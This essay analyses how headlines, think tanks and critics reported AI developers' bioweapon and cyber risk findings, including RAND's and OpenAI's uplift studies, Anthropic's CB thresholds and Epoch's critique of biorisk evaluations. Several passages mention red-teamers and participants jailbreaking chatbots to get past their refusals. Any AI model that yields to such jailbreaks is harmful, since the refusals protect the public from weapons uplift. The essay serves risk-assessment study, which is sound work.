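### The verdicts of 2026

When OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra in August 2026, outlets wrote quite different headlines from the same short statement. Reuters used "possible", and ETV Bharat used "possibly" in *OpenAI Flags Possibly 'Critical' Cybersecurity Capabilities Of Its Upcoming AI Model Astra* (2026). The ETV Bharat article explains that OpenAI was "no longer confident that the model is below its highest-risk category", which is a good plain translation of "cannot rule out", and adds that this was a warning, not a final verdict. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI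 slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, put the company's action in the headline and the doubt in the summary.

The summary on iClarified's page uses OpenAI's phrase "cannot rule out", so the stronger verb, "hits", came from iClarified.

On September 1, OpenAI announced that it now believed Astra met the threshold. iClarified's headline was wrong when it was published on August 8 but had now become accurate. It was still not a good report, because OpenAI's evidence in August was preliminary and further tests could have cleared the model. But critics would also be wrong to treat the exaggeration as evidence that the danger is absent, because a headline that overstates what a company knows may still be right about the model.

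In its September system card, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could "meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon". A headline saying that the model can help a beginner with a known weapon would be fair, though it would have overstated the verdict on Opus 4. Reporting only that Anthropic "cannot rule out" such help would now understate the finding. The remaining doubt is about novel weapons.

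The condition still matters because the public gets Fable, the version with strict safeguards. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) stated the condition in June by adding "with safeguards for high-risk requests" to the headline. The article repeats Anthropic's claim that its models can offer guidance beyond what is typically available online, which is a claim of uplift. It also reports that the safeguards activate in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average.

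In September, Anthropic described five cases in which working scientists had used Claude for research that could support biological weapons development, but it did not know whether the scientists meant any harm. Three outlets kept this separate doubt, about intent, in their headlines: CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* and Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026), which links to a New York Times report.

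HotHardware's headline refers to "attempts to build" weapons, and an attempt requires intent. In the story, Leong writes that the same methods serve both vaccines and weapons, which makes intent hard to identify. He also reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, thinks people rarely ask a model outright to build a bioweapon. The story contradicts the headline, and nobody at Anthropic had suggested the headline's stronger claim.

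Anthropic was much less hesitant about ability. According to CBS News, it wrote that the cases "provide evidence of capability" but could not show that anyone would ever use that capability to develop a weapon. A reporter would therefore misrepresent the report by calling all of it uncertain or by calling it proof of a weapons plot.

### Whether a headline has room for doubt

The need to keep headlines short, which journalists can cite in reply, explains little in these cases. "May be able to aid" has the same number of words as Fortune's "has the ability to aid". Changing Semafor's "raises" to "might raise" would have added one word. Time's accurate headline and Semafor's are both eight words long.

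Headline writers may also feel that "OpenAI warns" already signals uncertainty, which is true in "warns of a possible risk" but not in "warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability". The second phrase presents the ability as a fact, just as someone who warns that a bridge has collapsed is asserting that it has.

A stronger reply is that the story usually includes the caveat. At least seven of the ten pieces in the table mention the developer's doubt in the text or summary, including Fortune's and iClarified's, whose headlines do not. Semafor and IBTimes UK are the clear exceptions. But a caveat in the story helps only people who open it, and its position matters. NBC DFW's readers saw it at the top of the page, while Fortune's readers reached it after reading that the model "can" help novices.

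There is also a good case for making a serious warning sound serious. If a company thinks it may have built something that could help a terrorist start a pandemic, that is news, and a headline about "rigorous safety rules" undersells it. But reporters can convey alarm without claiming certainty. Perrigo's opening sentence mentions terrorists, bioweapons and a pandemic, and it is faithful to what Kaplan told him because it attributes the claim and keeps the word "might".

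The companies could make this mistake less likely. OpenAI labels a model "High" both when the model has demonstrably reached the threshold and when the company is treating it that way as a precaution, so a reporter who uses the label has to explain the doubt separately. A different label for precautionary cases, such as "provisionally High", would keep the doubt in a headline unless the writer deliberately removed it.

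## The charge that hedged negatives are read as an all-clear

Readers can overlook the uncertainty in a reassuring result as easily as in an alarming one. Researchers who find little or no uplift usually attach limits to the finding, such as the age of the models or the lack of laboratory work. Critics say that journalists and opponents of AI regulation forget these limits and treat the finding as an all-clear. The work of RAND, an American non-profit research institute, is a good test of the charge. Between October 2023 and December 2025, RAND published three papers on chatbots and biological attacks, and anyone who saw only the titles and announcements would think it had reversed its position twice.

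### RAND's reports of 2023 and 2024

For the first paper, RAND researchers posed as attackers and questioned chatbots, a method called red-teaming. RAND's newsletter item *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* (2023) reported that the chatbots gave answers that "could assist in planning a biological attack", but that it "remains to be seen" whether those answers posed a new level of threat beyond what people could already find online. The researchers had not yet compared chatbot users with people who had only the internet, so they could not say whether there was any uplift.

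Some of the coverage ignored this. The cybersecurity news site Dark Reading reported the same day, in *Chatbot Offers Roadmap for How to Conduct a Bio Weapons Attack* (2023), that jailbroken chatbots could give "in-depth, accurate instructions" for such attacks. Impakter was more careful, reporting that the chatbots had not given explicit instructions for making weapons and relaying the researchers' warning that they did not yet fully understand the practical effect. According to DailyAI (2024), Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, objected that a chatbot might save an attacker a little time over a search engine but could not do the hard laboratory work.

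Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) supplied the missing comparison in January with *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. They divided 12 three-person teams among four invented scenarios. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to write an attack plan. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had a chatbot. The study used two unnamed chatbots from the summer of 2023.

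Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless) for biological and for operational feasibility. The researchers calculated a viability score as the square root of the product of the two scores, so that clever logistics could not make up for hopeless biology. A plan with scores of 9 and 1 gets 3, whereas an ordinary average would give it 5.

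The internet-only plans averaged 3.52, and the plans written with a chatbot averaged 3.30. The difference of 0.22 had a p-value of 0.64, meaning that a difference at least that large would appear about 64 per cent of the time if chatbots had no effect. No plan reached the scale's satisfactory range.

The published scores imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −1.2 to +0.8 points for the chatbots' effect. Even at the top of that range, the average plan would have scored about 4.3, which is still problematic on the experts' scale, so the study was more informative about planning than its size suggests. Mouton and colleagues put the smallest change they could have detected at about one point, and estimated that they would have needed ten times as many teams to detect a change of 0.22.

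The study's main weakness was that it tested only chatbots with their safeguards switched on. One of the two refused so many detailed questions that the teams using it went back to ordinary searches. The result therefore does not show whether the chatbots lacked the knowledge or their safeguards blocked the answers.

The researchers also ran three extra teams. Two had a chatbot but little experience of biology or chatbots, and their plans came last and third from last out of 15. These teams were the closest in the study to the novices AI companies worry about, but the study had no similar team without a chatbot to compare them with. The third team was skilled at jailbreaking and scored highest, at 5.24, although fewer experts scored its plan and those experts skipped the group discussion that had lowered the other scores. The researchers attributed this team's success mostly to diligent reading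 of scientific papers, and concluded that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a chatbot.

RAND's "The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks" states that its results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". It concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the models of summer 2023, but did not measure how far beyond.

RAND described this result with varying confidence. In the abstract, as reproduced in a library catalogue, RAND reported that using existing models "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. The press release was headlined "Current Artificial Intelligence Does Not Meaningfully Increase Risk of a Biological Weapons Attack". In another newsletter item, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), RAND wrote that existing models "are not capable of helping to facilitate or plan such an attack".

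The abstract describes what the researchers could detect. The press release instead describes the size of a real-world risk, and extends the finding from planning to attacks and from two chatbots to artificial intelligence. The newsletter makes a claim about what models can do, which is too strong even for the planning exercise, because one team said its chatbot saved time. RAND kept the words "current" and "existing" throughout and called for further research, so it did not give an unqualified all-clear. But its own staff had made the finding sound firmer before any journalist wrote about it.

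DailyAI then gave the press release's headline as the report's title and explained the result as "ChatGPT isn't going to tell you anything you can't already Google". It noted in the same article that RAND had not named the models. It did quote Mouton's warning that future models might close the knowledge gap.

### A RAND paper with the opposite title

Brent and McKelvey (2025) concluded instead that AI models can already guide motivated users towards a biological weapon. Their paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND on 31 December, draws on conversations with three models from 2024: Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reported that the models gave accurate guidance on producing a live virus, which they treated as a test case for other viruses. They also warned that flawed safety tests may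 create "a false sense of security".

They mainly argued against the belief that tacit knowledge, practical skill that is hard to write down, protects the public from novices. They discussed a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. From this and other cases they identified what makes such projects succeed, and argued that a model can put those elements into words. One man's success with chemistry shows that the barrier is not absolute, but it is weaker evidence about work with living viruses, and weaker still about the difference a chatbot would have made.

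The 2024 report by Mouton and colleagues asked whether people with a chatbot wrote better plans than people without one, while Brent and McKelvey asked whether a model's instructions were accurate. Accurate instructions are a necessary part of the danger, but the word "increase" in Brent and McKelvey's title implies a comparison with what people could do without the model, and conversations with a model do not provide that comparison.

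The 2025 paper and the 2024 report do not refute each other. The paper covers later models and uses a different method, and the report's null result for 2023 chatbots is no evidence about their successors. The models in the 2025 paper were also at least a year old when it came out, so "contemporary" was a generous description.

| RAND publication | Claim in the title or announcement | What the researchers did | Compared with internet-only users? |
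|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Chatbots "could assist in planning a biological attack" | Questioned chatbots while posing as attackers | Not yet |
| January 2024 | Current AI "Does Not Meaningfully Increase Risk" | Had experts score plans by 12 teams | Yes: 0.22 points lower with a chatbot, not significant |
| December 2025 | Contemporary models "Increase Biological Weapons Risk" | Questioned three models from 2024 | No |

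Only the January 2024 researchers measured uplift, so their claim has the best evidence behind it, but newer models have also made it the most outdated.

### OpenAI's study of GPT-4

Six days after RAND's January newsletter, OpenAI published a larger experiment in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). Fifty biologists with PhDs and fifty people with at least one university biology course answered questions about five stages of making a biological threat. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. The biologists with GPT-4 used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions, whereas the students with GPT-4 used the ordinary one and lost time trying to get round its refusals.

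Specialists who did not know which participants had used GPT-4 scored the answers out of ten. With GPT-4, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher for the biologists and 0.25 higher for the students, and completeness was 0.82 and 0.41 points higher, respectively. GPT-4 did not save time, make the tasks feel easier or lead to more innovative answers. None of the differences was statistically significant after OpenAI adjusted for the number of comparisons.

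OpenAI described this as "at most a mild uplift" and said the uplift was "not large enough to be conclusive". The second phrase is sound, but the first is hard to justify if "at most" means an upper limit, because OpenAI acknowledged that with 100 participants it could detect only very large effects. The participants also could not use GPT-4's browsing or data analysis tools, which OpenAI thought could make the model noticeably more useful.

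The adjustment also caused an argument. Researchers who run many comparisons will find some apparently significant differences by luck. With ten independent comparisons and no real effects, there is a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm at the usual 5 per cent level. OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 per cent by the number of comparisons. Five measures, five tasks and two cohorts make 50 comparisons. Correcting for all 50 would lower the level to 0.1 per cent, and a difference between two groups of 25 people would have to be about twice as large to count as significant.

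OpenAI added in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy and so had not made the correction. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, called the footnote's reasoning "extremely dubious" and an average gain of 0.88 points "a lot". The correction suits researchers who search many outcomes for something interesting, but the critics argued that OpenAI had one obvious question from the start, which was whether people gave more accurate answers with GPT-4.

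OpenAI came close to conceding this. It wrote that in tests of dangerous capabilities, missing a real effect may do far more harm than a false alarm, and that standard methods guard mainly against false alarms. In OpenAI's defence, it reported five measures, of which accuracy was only one, and the correction is meant to prevent people from singling out a measure after seeing the results. OpenAI also published the footnote that its critics used against it.

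Even if the 0.88-point gain had been statistically significant, it would not have settled whether GPT-4 was dangerous, because it was a gain in written answers and OpenAI did not know how large a gain should cause concern. OpenAI also tried counting the participants who scored at least eight out of ten. On almost every task, more participants reached that score with GPT-4 than without it, but these differences were not significant either. This was a "cannot rule out" result, although OpenAI did not use the phrase.

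Many outlets reported OpenAI's GPT-4 finding as good news. Bloomberg's headline was *OpenAI says GPT-4 poses little risk of helping create bioweapons*, and Gizmodo's was *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Probably Won’t Make a Bioweapon*, though Gizmodo's article was plainly sarcastic about the reassurance. DeepLearning.AI, an education company, titled its summary *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low* and wrote of "negligible additional risk". Quartz opened by saying that GPT-4 "doesn't pose a risk of helping people create biological threats", but immediately added that this did not put readers in the clear.

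OpenAI had described a small amount of help, but Business Insider's *ChatGPT probably won't help create biological weapons, OpenAI says* (2024) reported "only a slight chance" that GPT-4 could help at all. Help can be small even when it is certain, as with a map that saves every hiker five minutes. OpenAI never estimated how likely GPT-4 was to help somebody make a weapon, and participants in its study had on average done slightly better with it.

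Several writers do report the finding's limits. The Independent's *ChatGPT creator building ‘early warning system’ for AI biological weapon* has "probably won't happen" in its headline but reports that the finding was not conclusive. Silicon Republic quotes that caveat and OpenAI's uncertainty about what the increases meant. The blog post *OpenAI says there’s only a small chance ChatGPT will help create bioweapons* quotes a news story almost line by line, adding "Uh, great?", "Um, splendid?" and, after the footnote on significance, "Ah, superb?"

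The most accurate short version was the headline of Anders (2024), *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says*, because "slightly easier" describes an amount of help. Even so, it turns a test of written answers into a claim about making weapons. At the other extreme, DailyAI's *OpenAI says GPT-4 could help you make a bioweapon, maybe* (2024) treated the same numbers as a reason for caution after RAND's reassurance. The headlines could differ this much because the data were compatible with both no help and a fair amount of it.

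### The lesson drawn for regulation

The all-clear reading matters most when somebody wants to base a policy on it, as the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, did in April 2024. Its commentary *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats Is a Lesson* argues that experts warned of disaster in 2023, some called for a ban on open-source models, and closer study then showed that chatbots did not significantly add to the danger. It cites RAND's January report and OpenAI's experiment, and quotes the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, a body set up by Congress, as finding that large language models do "not significantly increase the risk of the creation of a bioweapon". It concludes that politicians would have stifled innovation without making anyone safer if they had acted on the early warnings.

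There are good reasons for this view. Some of the 2023 coverage claimed more than anyone had shown. Mouton and colleagues counted only 36 attacks with biological weapons among 209,706 terrorist attacks in 50 years, with a median death toll of zero. OpenAI found that step-by-step information was already easy to find online, and suggested that attackers were more likely held back by a lack of laboratory access and expertise. If so, rules on laboratories and materials would work whether an attacker used a textbook or a chatbot. ITIF preferred rules of that kind, which do not single out any technology, and one can agree with that while still thinking that chatbots help a little.

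But the commentary treats hedged findings as settled. It says experts warned that AI tools "would" make bioterrorism "horrifyingly easy". Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) trace that phrase to a Vox article, which warned that ChatGPT "could" do so. ITIF also says that RAND's second report "essentially reverses the tone" of the first. The tone did change, but the first report had left open the question that the second one tested. ITIF also quotes OpenAI's "at most a mild uplift" but omits that OpenAI acknowledged the result was inconclusive and called for urgent further work.

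A larger problem is that both experiments studied models from 2023, while a regulation can last for decades. The experiments were reasonable evidence against an immediate ban on those models, but no evidence against requiring developers to test later ones, which is roughly what the researchers wanted to keep doing. ITIF could reply that it objected only to premature rules, but its account leaves out how quickly its evidence could go out of date.

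Walsh (2024) had set out the main objection a month earlier in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. RAND had tested whether people could write a plan and OpenAI had tested whether they could find information, so any conclusion about the risk of an attack or the creation of a threat "may be an overstatement". Mouton and colleagues had made a similar point in their notes, citing the computer scientist Andrew Ng's comparison that planning to win an Olympic medal is very different from winning one.

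Walsh also questioned how much each experiment could show. A participant in OpenAI's study who missed an early step got no credit for correct later steps in that part, so someone who knew almost all the steps could still get a very low score. Because RAND had not named its chatbots, nobody could check whether the result held for other models. He thought policymakers should use the two studies mainly to design better ones.

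His objection also limits what alarming studies can prove. If a plan is too far from a weapon for a null result to be reassuring, then a positive result about plans cannot show that a weapon is within reach. That includes the result of the planning trial in which Anthropic's Opus 4 helped participants a good deal. Null results have a further limit, because a chatbot that doesn't help with planning might still help someone fix a failed experiment. Neither RAND nor OpenAI tested that in 2024, and the first large laboratory trial of novices did not report its results until 2026.

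### "Not crossed" in 2026

By 2026 the companies' negative findings had changed. In June Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, but said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The definition of the threshold limits this finding, as do the data. A reader who takes "not CB-2" to mean "no dangerous help" repeats the mistake of 2024 with much less excuse, because Anthropic said the model could help attackers.

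Anthropic's two statements are compatible because CB-2 covers the whole development of a weapon. Suppose, with invented numbers, that development has five stages and testers think the model has an 80 per cent chance of being able to replace a specialist at each one. If the stages are independent, the chance that it can do so at all five is 33 per cent. The testers would be right to say that the model has probably not crossed the threshold. They would also expect it to be able to replace a specialist at four of the five stages, which might be enough for a team that already had a specialist for the fifth.

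Clear examples of people reading these verdicts as an all-clear are harder to find than in 2024. A few careful reports, such as Help Net Security's on Claude Fable 5, do not show that the press has learned to read such verdicts better. Still, Anthropic's customers could see the company blocking biology questions, which makes it hard to write that there was nothing to worry about.

The more serious criticism has come from people who accept the verdicts. Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 in September agreed that the model was unlikely to have crossed CB-2, but they thought the evidence was thin. Most of it was subjective judgments by specialists who had watched the model fail at strategy, original ideas or well-calibrated advice. There may have been fewer than ten specialists, and only three assessed the model's help with chemical weapons.

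The reviewers also suspected that one automated test, which involved modelling and designing RNA sequences, underestimated the model. Anthropic gave human participants two to three hours. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), which would cost a customer $50. Experts in the field earn roughly $150 to $250 an hour. The reviewers estimated that the humans had between two and ten times the model's resources, and asked Anthropic to show how the score changes when the model has more. If it rises steeply, the small budget accounts for part of the reassuring result.

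The reviewers were most troubled that no outsider had checked the verdict. Anthropic had let other organisations examine a near-final version of the model for other dangers, such as acting autonomously, but it disclosed no such assessment for chemical and biological weapons. The reviewers wanted an assessor with access to the private data to publish a conclusion, as SecureBio had done for an earlier Anthropic risk report. They had only the public evidence, so their agreement with Anthropic is weaker support than it may sound.

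A critic of the Mythos 5 verdict has argued that thresholds like CB-2 favor a finding of "not crossed." A company needs evidence about nearly the whole path to a working weapon to find that a model has crossed, but only one missing or uncertain stage to find that it has not. Because no ethical test covers the whole path, some stage will always be uncertain, and a company acting in good faith can keep finding "not crossed" while its model improves at everything the company can measure.

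The argument is right about CB-2 but does not apply to every threshold defined by a finished weapon, because the result depends on who has the burden of proof. Under the policy that Anthropic applied to Opus 4 in 2025, doubt alone was enough to require stricter protections, so an uncertain stage counted in favour of caution. What Anthropic had promised to do while unsure mattered more than how it defined the danger. Anthropic added protections for Mythos 5 anyway, but the critic objects that it did so at its own discretion, with no prior commitment that would have forced it to.

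The critic would keep CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and add warning levels between them. Each level would depend on something a company can measure, such as how much time a model saves in an uplift trial or how often a human has to correct it. The company would announce the levels, and the protections attached to them, before it saw the results. For example, before its 16-person exercises on Mythos 5.2, Anthropic could have committed to adopting a particular safeguard if ten participants could not have finished without the model. Outsiders could then have checked whether it did so.

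Warnings would probably come early and often, though, because models tend to outgrow tests of separate skills, as they did OpenAI's virology questions. The critic did not say where the warning levels should be and admitted to lacking the expertise to set them. Timed trials with human participants would be harder for a model to outgrow than a set of questions, but they are slow and expensive, and companies now release new models every few months.

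## The case for discounting developers' verdicts

Some readers give little weight to developers' verdicts, whether alarming or reassuring, because the tests may be too weak to support any conclusion and because the companies may gain from what they report. These are separate objections, since either problem can exist without the other.

### What eight developers had published

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, made the most systematic case against the tests in June 2025, three weeks after the release of Opus 4. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) compared what eight developers had disclosed about their biological tests.

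| Developer | Model | What it had published |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | Ten tests, some with explicit risk thresholds |
| OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini | Four tests, without clear thresholds |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Five tests, mostly multiple-choice, without clear thresholds |
| Meta | Llama 4 | A statement that it had tested, with almost no detail |
| xAI | None | A list of four tests it had considered using |
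| Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek | None | Nothing that Ho and Berg could find |

Half of these companies had therefore given readers no verdict to discount, but that did not show their models were safe. Ho and Berg considered OpenAI's o4-mini broadly as capable as Opus 4, yet outsiders did not know how it would have done in Anthropic's planning trial. Opus 4 probably looked more dangerous than its rivals partly because Anthropic had tested it more thoroughly.

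Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that a computer can mark, made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's tests, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. In early 2023 models mostly scored below human experts on the public biology benchmarks. By mid-2025 they clearly outscored the experts on most of them and were approaching perfect scores. Researchers call such benchmarks saturated.

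Ho and Berg doubted that these scores revealed much about weapons. One widely used set, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, reminded them of a science quiz. In another, models had to spot errors that the designers had planted in published laboratory protocols, but a real attacker could look up the correct version.

Ho and Berg had a higher opinion of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical troubleshooting. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities, and the best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 43.8 per cent. Anthropic called the test saturated because models had beaten the experts. Ho and Berg disagreed because 43.8 per cent is far from a perfect score. Both had a point, because once a model beats the experts, a developer can no longer use the test to clear it, but the test can still show whether the next model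 is better. Ho and Berg then overlooked this exception when they concluded that the public benchmarks were "essentially entirely saturated".

Outsiders knew even less about the other tests. In the Opus 4 planning trial, Anthropic set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times an internet-only baseline of 25 per cent, or 125 per cent. That threshold made sense only if scores could go above 100 per cent, since a group scoring 100 per cent would have reached just four times the baseline. Anthropic had published neither the range of possible scores nor the marking scheme. Ho and Berg accepted that a detailed marking scheme might help an attacker, but the range of scores would not.

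The reviewers concluded that the existing tests "do not provide strong evidence that LLMs can enable amateurs to develop bioweapons", but also that Anthropic was "largely justified" in applying ASL-3 to Opus 4. The tests covered a fair part of the path to a weapon and the models kept passing them, so the danger was plausible. Anthropic's policy required the protections if the company was in doubt, and the tests were too weak to settle the question. A sceptic can cite the review against a headline claiming that Opus 4 helps terrorists, but not against the decision to apply the protections.

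### The 2024 critique

Six months earlier, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) had been more sceptical about the danger itself in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They examined two threat models, one in which a chatbot helps someone find information and plan an attack, and another in which specialised biological software helps someone design a more harmful agent. They found that the research on both was at an early stage, often speculative, and limited in its methods and transparency.

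Their criticisms of the chatbot studies were specific. An early experiment at MIT, in which students used chatbots to research a pandemic, had no comparison group using only the internet. Anthropic had reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 without giving the number of participants or saying clearly whether the result was statistically significant. One contractor, Gryphon Scientific, had taken part in three of the four studies. No study had tested whether better information improved the chances of success at later steps, such as getting materials, doing the laboratory work and releasing the weapon.

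The data needed to train the specialised software were scarce and expensive, and Peppin and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had used the software to cause real harm. They called biological harm from AI "a future risk rather than an immediate threat", but said that dismissing it would be irresponsible.

Other biosecurity researchers shared some of these doubts. Lentzos and colleagues called the anticipated risk "hypothetical" and argued that the skill needed to handle living organisms is a greater barrier than access to them. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, warned that focusing only on AI could draw effort away from fixing basic gaps in biosecurity, since non-experts could already cause biological harm without AI.

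Peppin and colleagues also made a mistake in their table's caption, which states that every study with an internet comparison found a "non-significant increase in risk". RAND's teams with chatbots scored slightly lower than those without, and the table itself lists the significance of Anthropic's result as unclear.

Like RAND's 2024 result, their reassurance covered only existing models, and it was soon out of date. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that by April 2025 OpenAI had revised its assessment and thought its models were approaching High capability.

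The complaints about method have held up better. In a June 2026 guest post for Cremieux, *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist objected that Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 named several biological tests but did not disclose their inputs, their settings or the model's answers. The biologist instead checked BioMysteryBench, a public benchmark that Anthropic uses to test biological data analysis, and reported finding several errors within an hour. One question asked which human organ a dataset came from, although the genes were from a mouse.

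If Anthropic was careless with a benchmark that anyone could inspect, it might also have been careless with the private ones. That inference is reasonable but weak, because the biologist had not checked every question, admitted that some of the criticisms might be wrong, and relied on another company's AI model for some of the checking. Also, a wrong answer key usually marks correct answers as wrong, so such mistakes would more often make a model look less capable than it is.

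### Marketing and regulatory capture

Critics who question developers' motives make two different accusations. One is that a warning serves as advertising, because it implies that the product is powerful enough to need guarding. The other is that the company wants regulatory capture, meaning rules that favor established firms and burden their competitors. Entrepreneur conflated the two in April 2026 when it described an accusation of "regulatory capture" as a complaint about marketing. Advertising is aimed at customers, while regulatory capture depends on lawmakers, so evidence for one accusation is not evidence for the other.

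David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the White House's adviser on AI, made the best-known accusation. In October 2025 he wrote that Anthropic was running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Lee (2025), in *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, reported that Sacks was quoting Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who had shared an essay about being "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading, so the accusation was not a response to a weapons verdict.

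Yann LeCun, then still at Meta, made a similar charge over a study that described a cyberattack carried out largely by AI. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* covers his claim that companies were using questionable studies to get rules that would disadvantage open models. In 2026, in a dispute about finding software flaws, he called the alarm over Claude Mythos Preview "BS from self-delusion", according to Telecomlive's *Meta’s most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun*. That was a different accusation, because a company that has deluded itself believes its own warnings.

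Entrepreneur's article could easily mislead readers into thinking that Sacks's criticism of the warnings about Mythos concerned biological weapons, which the article mentions shortly before. The remark about weapons came from Roman Yampolskiy, an AI researcher, while Anthropic's stated worry was hacking. An unnamed industry figure who told the Washington Examiner's *Security expert* (2026) that some of Anthropic's claims about Mythos were "exaggerated" was also talking about hacking.

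Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, regards Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon as "security theater", according to *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear*, the institute's summary of a WIRED story. She argues that if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, a classifier meant to block them has nothing to block. Her argument is mainly about evidence, and it applies less well to biology, where much of the relevant knowledge is in published papers.

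The anonymous biologist came closest to making the accusation about motive, charging Anthropic with "fear-mongering" about biology and "openly inviting regulatory action". But the biologist expected that regulation to hurt Anthropic along with everyone else, so the charge is more one of recklessness than of regulatory capture. Some anonymous commenters on internet forums have also mocked OpenAI's bioweapons warnings as marketing. The prominent critics were objecting to warnings about AI in general or about hacking, so anyone who cites them against a verdict about weapons is extending their argument.

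The extension has some basis. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed an open letter asking Congress for more safeguards against AI-assisted bioweapons (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*). So companies do use fears about weapons to ask for rules. Whether the rules would favour incumbents depends on what they require. Compulsory testing of AI models would burden small developers more than large ones, while checks on companies that sell DNA would burden neither.

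### The replies

Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Reid Hoffman, a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock, defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys", though Fortune (2025) noted that Greylock had invested in the company.

The usefulness a developer gives up through its safeguards is a better reply to the charge of publicity-seeking than anyone's testimony to its character. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic called biology and medicine the greatest opportunity for AI to benefit the world, and admitted that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". It said this after loosening the safeguards in August 2026, which cut the number of biology questions passed to a weaker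 model by about 85 per cent, according to The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe': Anthropic reopens biology on its top model*. A company that wanted only publicity could have issued the warning with lighter restrictions.

A sceptic can answer that the expense makes the advertisement convincing. Few of Anthropic's customers are biologists, and the rest may be impressed by a model that has to be restricted. The expense is therefore evidence against the theory, but it doesn't disprove it.

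Regulatory capture looks less plausible as a plan after June 2026. On June 12 the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because it feared hacking, and it lifted the restrictions on June 30. Anthropic itself had raised those fears, and the rule restricted its own products. LeCun condemned the ban, telling an audience in Paris "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no", according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026). The ban doesn't rule out capture as a motive, because a company can want regulation and get the wrong kind.

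The companies had also committed themselves before they knew the results. Anthropic pledged in 2023 not to release certain models without adequate protections, and Perrigo described Opus 4 as the first real test of that pledge. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company started preparing the protections when its newest model was Claude Sonnet 3.7, which did not need them. OpenAI had published its own rule for High models in a footnote, quoted by the technology site BGR, before it launched ChatGPT agent.

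This makes it unlikely that either company invented its verdict to promote a launch. It is weaker evidence about the policies themselves, which the companies wrote, follow voluntarily and can rewrite. Obsolete accused Anthropic of quietly retreating from its safety commitments on the day it released Opus 4.

Some outside specialists are at least as worried as the companies. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, thinks developers should censor a wider range of biological information and share it only with approved users, according to MIT Media Lab's *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*. He has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, so he is not wholly independent. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that RAND researchers have been exploring how AI agents might lower the expertise needed to make bioweapons.

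David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, found a chatbot's answers so disturbing that he refused to name the company or the pathogen. Futurism reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both played down such experts' alarm, and that one reply stressed the difference between "plausible-sounding text" and real help. If fear sold chatbots, as the marketing theory holds, the companies should have welcomed the alarm. A defender of the theory could say that they prefer fear that comes with a description of their safeguards.

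### What a motive can show

A company's motives affect how much its verdict should change a reader's mind. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model could help a novice make a weapon, and then learns the developer's verdict. The reader's new estimate depends on how often that kind of company would issue a warning if the model had that ability and how often if it did not.

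| Kind of company | Warns if the ability is present | Warns if it is absent | Reader's estimate after a warning | Reader's estimate after an all-clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid but cautious | 90% | 30% | 43% | 3% |
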